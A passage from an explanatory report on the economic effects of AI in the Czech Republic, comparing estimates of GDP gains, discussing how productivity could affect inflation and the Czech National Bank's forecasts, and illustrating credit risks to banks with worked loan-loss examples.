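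Part of the difference between 0.7% and 1.8% may come from what each figure measures. When firms become more productive, they usually invest more, and the extra capital raises GDP further. In a standard growth model where labour receives 57% of income, a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity eventually increases GDP by about 1.2% (0.7 ÷ 0.57). Auer and Švéda probably also assume greater exposure, wider adoption or larger savings per task.

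Švéda co-wrote both the brief and the forthcoming paper, so the two are not independent. Until the paper's assumptions are public, the 0.7% estimate is better documented. Neither estimate measures growth that has already happened.

### Effects on inflation

AI can reduce inflation by slowing the rise in the labour cost of each unit of output. This cost grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth. If wages rise by 6% and productivity by 2%, the cost rises by about 4%. If AI added another percentage point to productivity growth, the cost would rise by about 3%, and firms would have less reason to increase prices.

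The published estimates suggest a much smaller effect. In *Wage growth in the historical context*, a box in the Czech National Bank's Summer 2026 Monetary Policy Report, Molnár, Schmidtmayer and Šnobl (2026) report that Czech wages grew by 8.1% in the first quarter of 2026. They consider 4.5% consistent with the bank's inflation target, so wage growth was 3.6 percentage points above that rate. A productivity gain of 0.14 points a year would offset about 4% of the difference. Even if the 1.8% gain in GDP came entirely from higher productivity and arrived within five years, it would offset only about a tenth of it.

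Livorova and Švéda also expect the gains to be uneven. If AI makes software firms more productive and they raise pay, restaurants may have to pay more to keep their staff, even though AI has not helped them serve more meals. Restaurants' costs would then rise, and their prices might too.

Molnár and colleagues provide some evidence that wages in different sectors move together. Between late 2019 and early 2026, wages rose by 40% to 50% in most sectors. Productivity growth varied much more between sectors. In 2024 and 2025 it recovered in information and communication technology, trade, transport and construction, but in manufacturing it did not recover enough to offset higher wages.

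These figures do not show an effect of AI, and Molnár and colleagues do not mention AI. Construction and transport use relatively little AI, and construction was recovering from an earlier sharp fall in productivity. Firms had also kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and the period of high inflation. As they stopped doing so, output per worker recovered.

AI can also raise inflation in the short run. According to Gambacorta's speech, the effect depends on whether people anticipate the gains from AI. If households expect higher incomes and firms expect higher profits, they may spend and invest more before AI has increased what the economy can produce. Demand then grows faster than supply, and prices rise. If nobody anticipates the gains, supply grows first and inflation falls.

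In November 2025, Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, also described ways AI could raise or lower inflation, while his colleague Christopher Waller hoped that AI would let real incomes grow without adding to inflation, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). The brief does not discuss extra demand and gives no Czech estimate for any of these effects.

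### The Czech National Bank's forecast

In the Czech National Bank's Winter 2026 report, Moučka and Vivodíková explain that the bank slightly raised its forecast for labour productivity growth in 2025 and the following period because investment in AI could increase productivity. They do not say by how much. The revision was "expert-based", meaning that the bank's economists used their judgement instead of calculating the effect.

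The summer box by Molnár and colleagues reports that the bank expects productivity to keep recovering. It does not say how much of the recovery, if any, the bank attributes to AI.

If the bank expected too much from AI, it might overestimate how fast the economy could grow without causing inflation and set interest rates too low. If it expected too little, it might keep rates higher than necessary, which would reduce investment and employment. A slight revision to its expectations carries little risk of a large mistake.

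### Risks to banks

Livorova and Švéda are concerned about loans to employees in regions and sectors that adapt slowly, because these people may struggle to find new jobs. Gambacorta also describes how disruption in the labour market could lead to defaults.

A bank's losses would depend partly on where it lends. Suppose a bank has lent CZK 10 billion to households in one district. Each year, 1% of this lending defaults and the bank recovers 80% of the amount in default, so it loses CZK 20 million. If job losses doubled the default rate, the annual loss would rise to CZK 40 million. If the bank had instead spread the lending equally over ten districts and the default rate doubled in only one, the annual loss would rise to CZK 22 million.

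The most exposed districts are not necessarily the riskiest for banks. A smaller town with one large office employer could have lower average exposure than Prague but suffer more if that employer cut jobs, because other work would be harder to find.

Loans to firms carry a different risk, because a company that does not adopt AI may lose customers to competitors that do, even if AI could affect little of its own work. Small firms use AI less than large ones, and the European evidence suggests they also gain less from it, so a bank that lends mainly to small businesses could face more defaults. But AI could also reduce a bank's losses, because borrowers that become more productive are better able to repay.

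These risks are inferred, because the brief has no data on loans. The central bank could estimate them by comparing repayment records for borrowers in more and less exposed occupations, and for firms that do and don't use AI.
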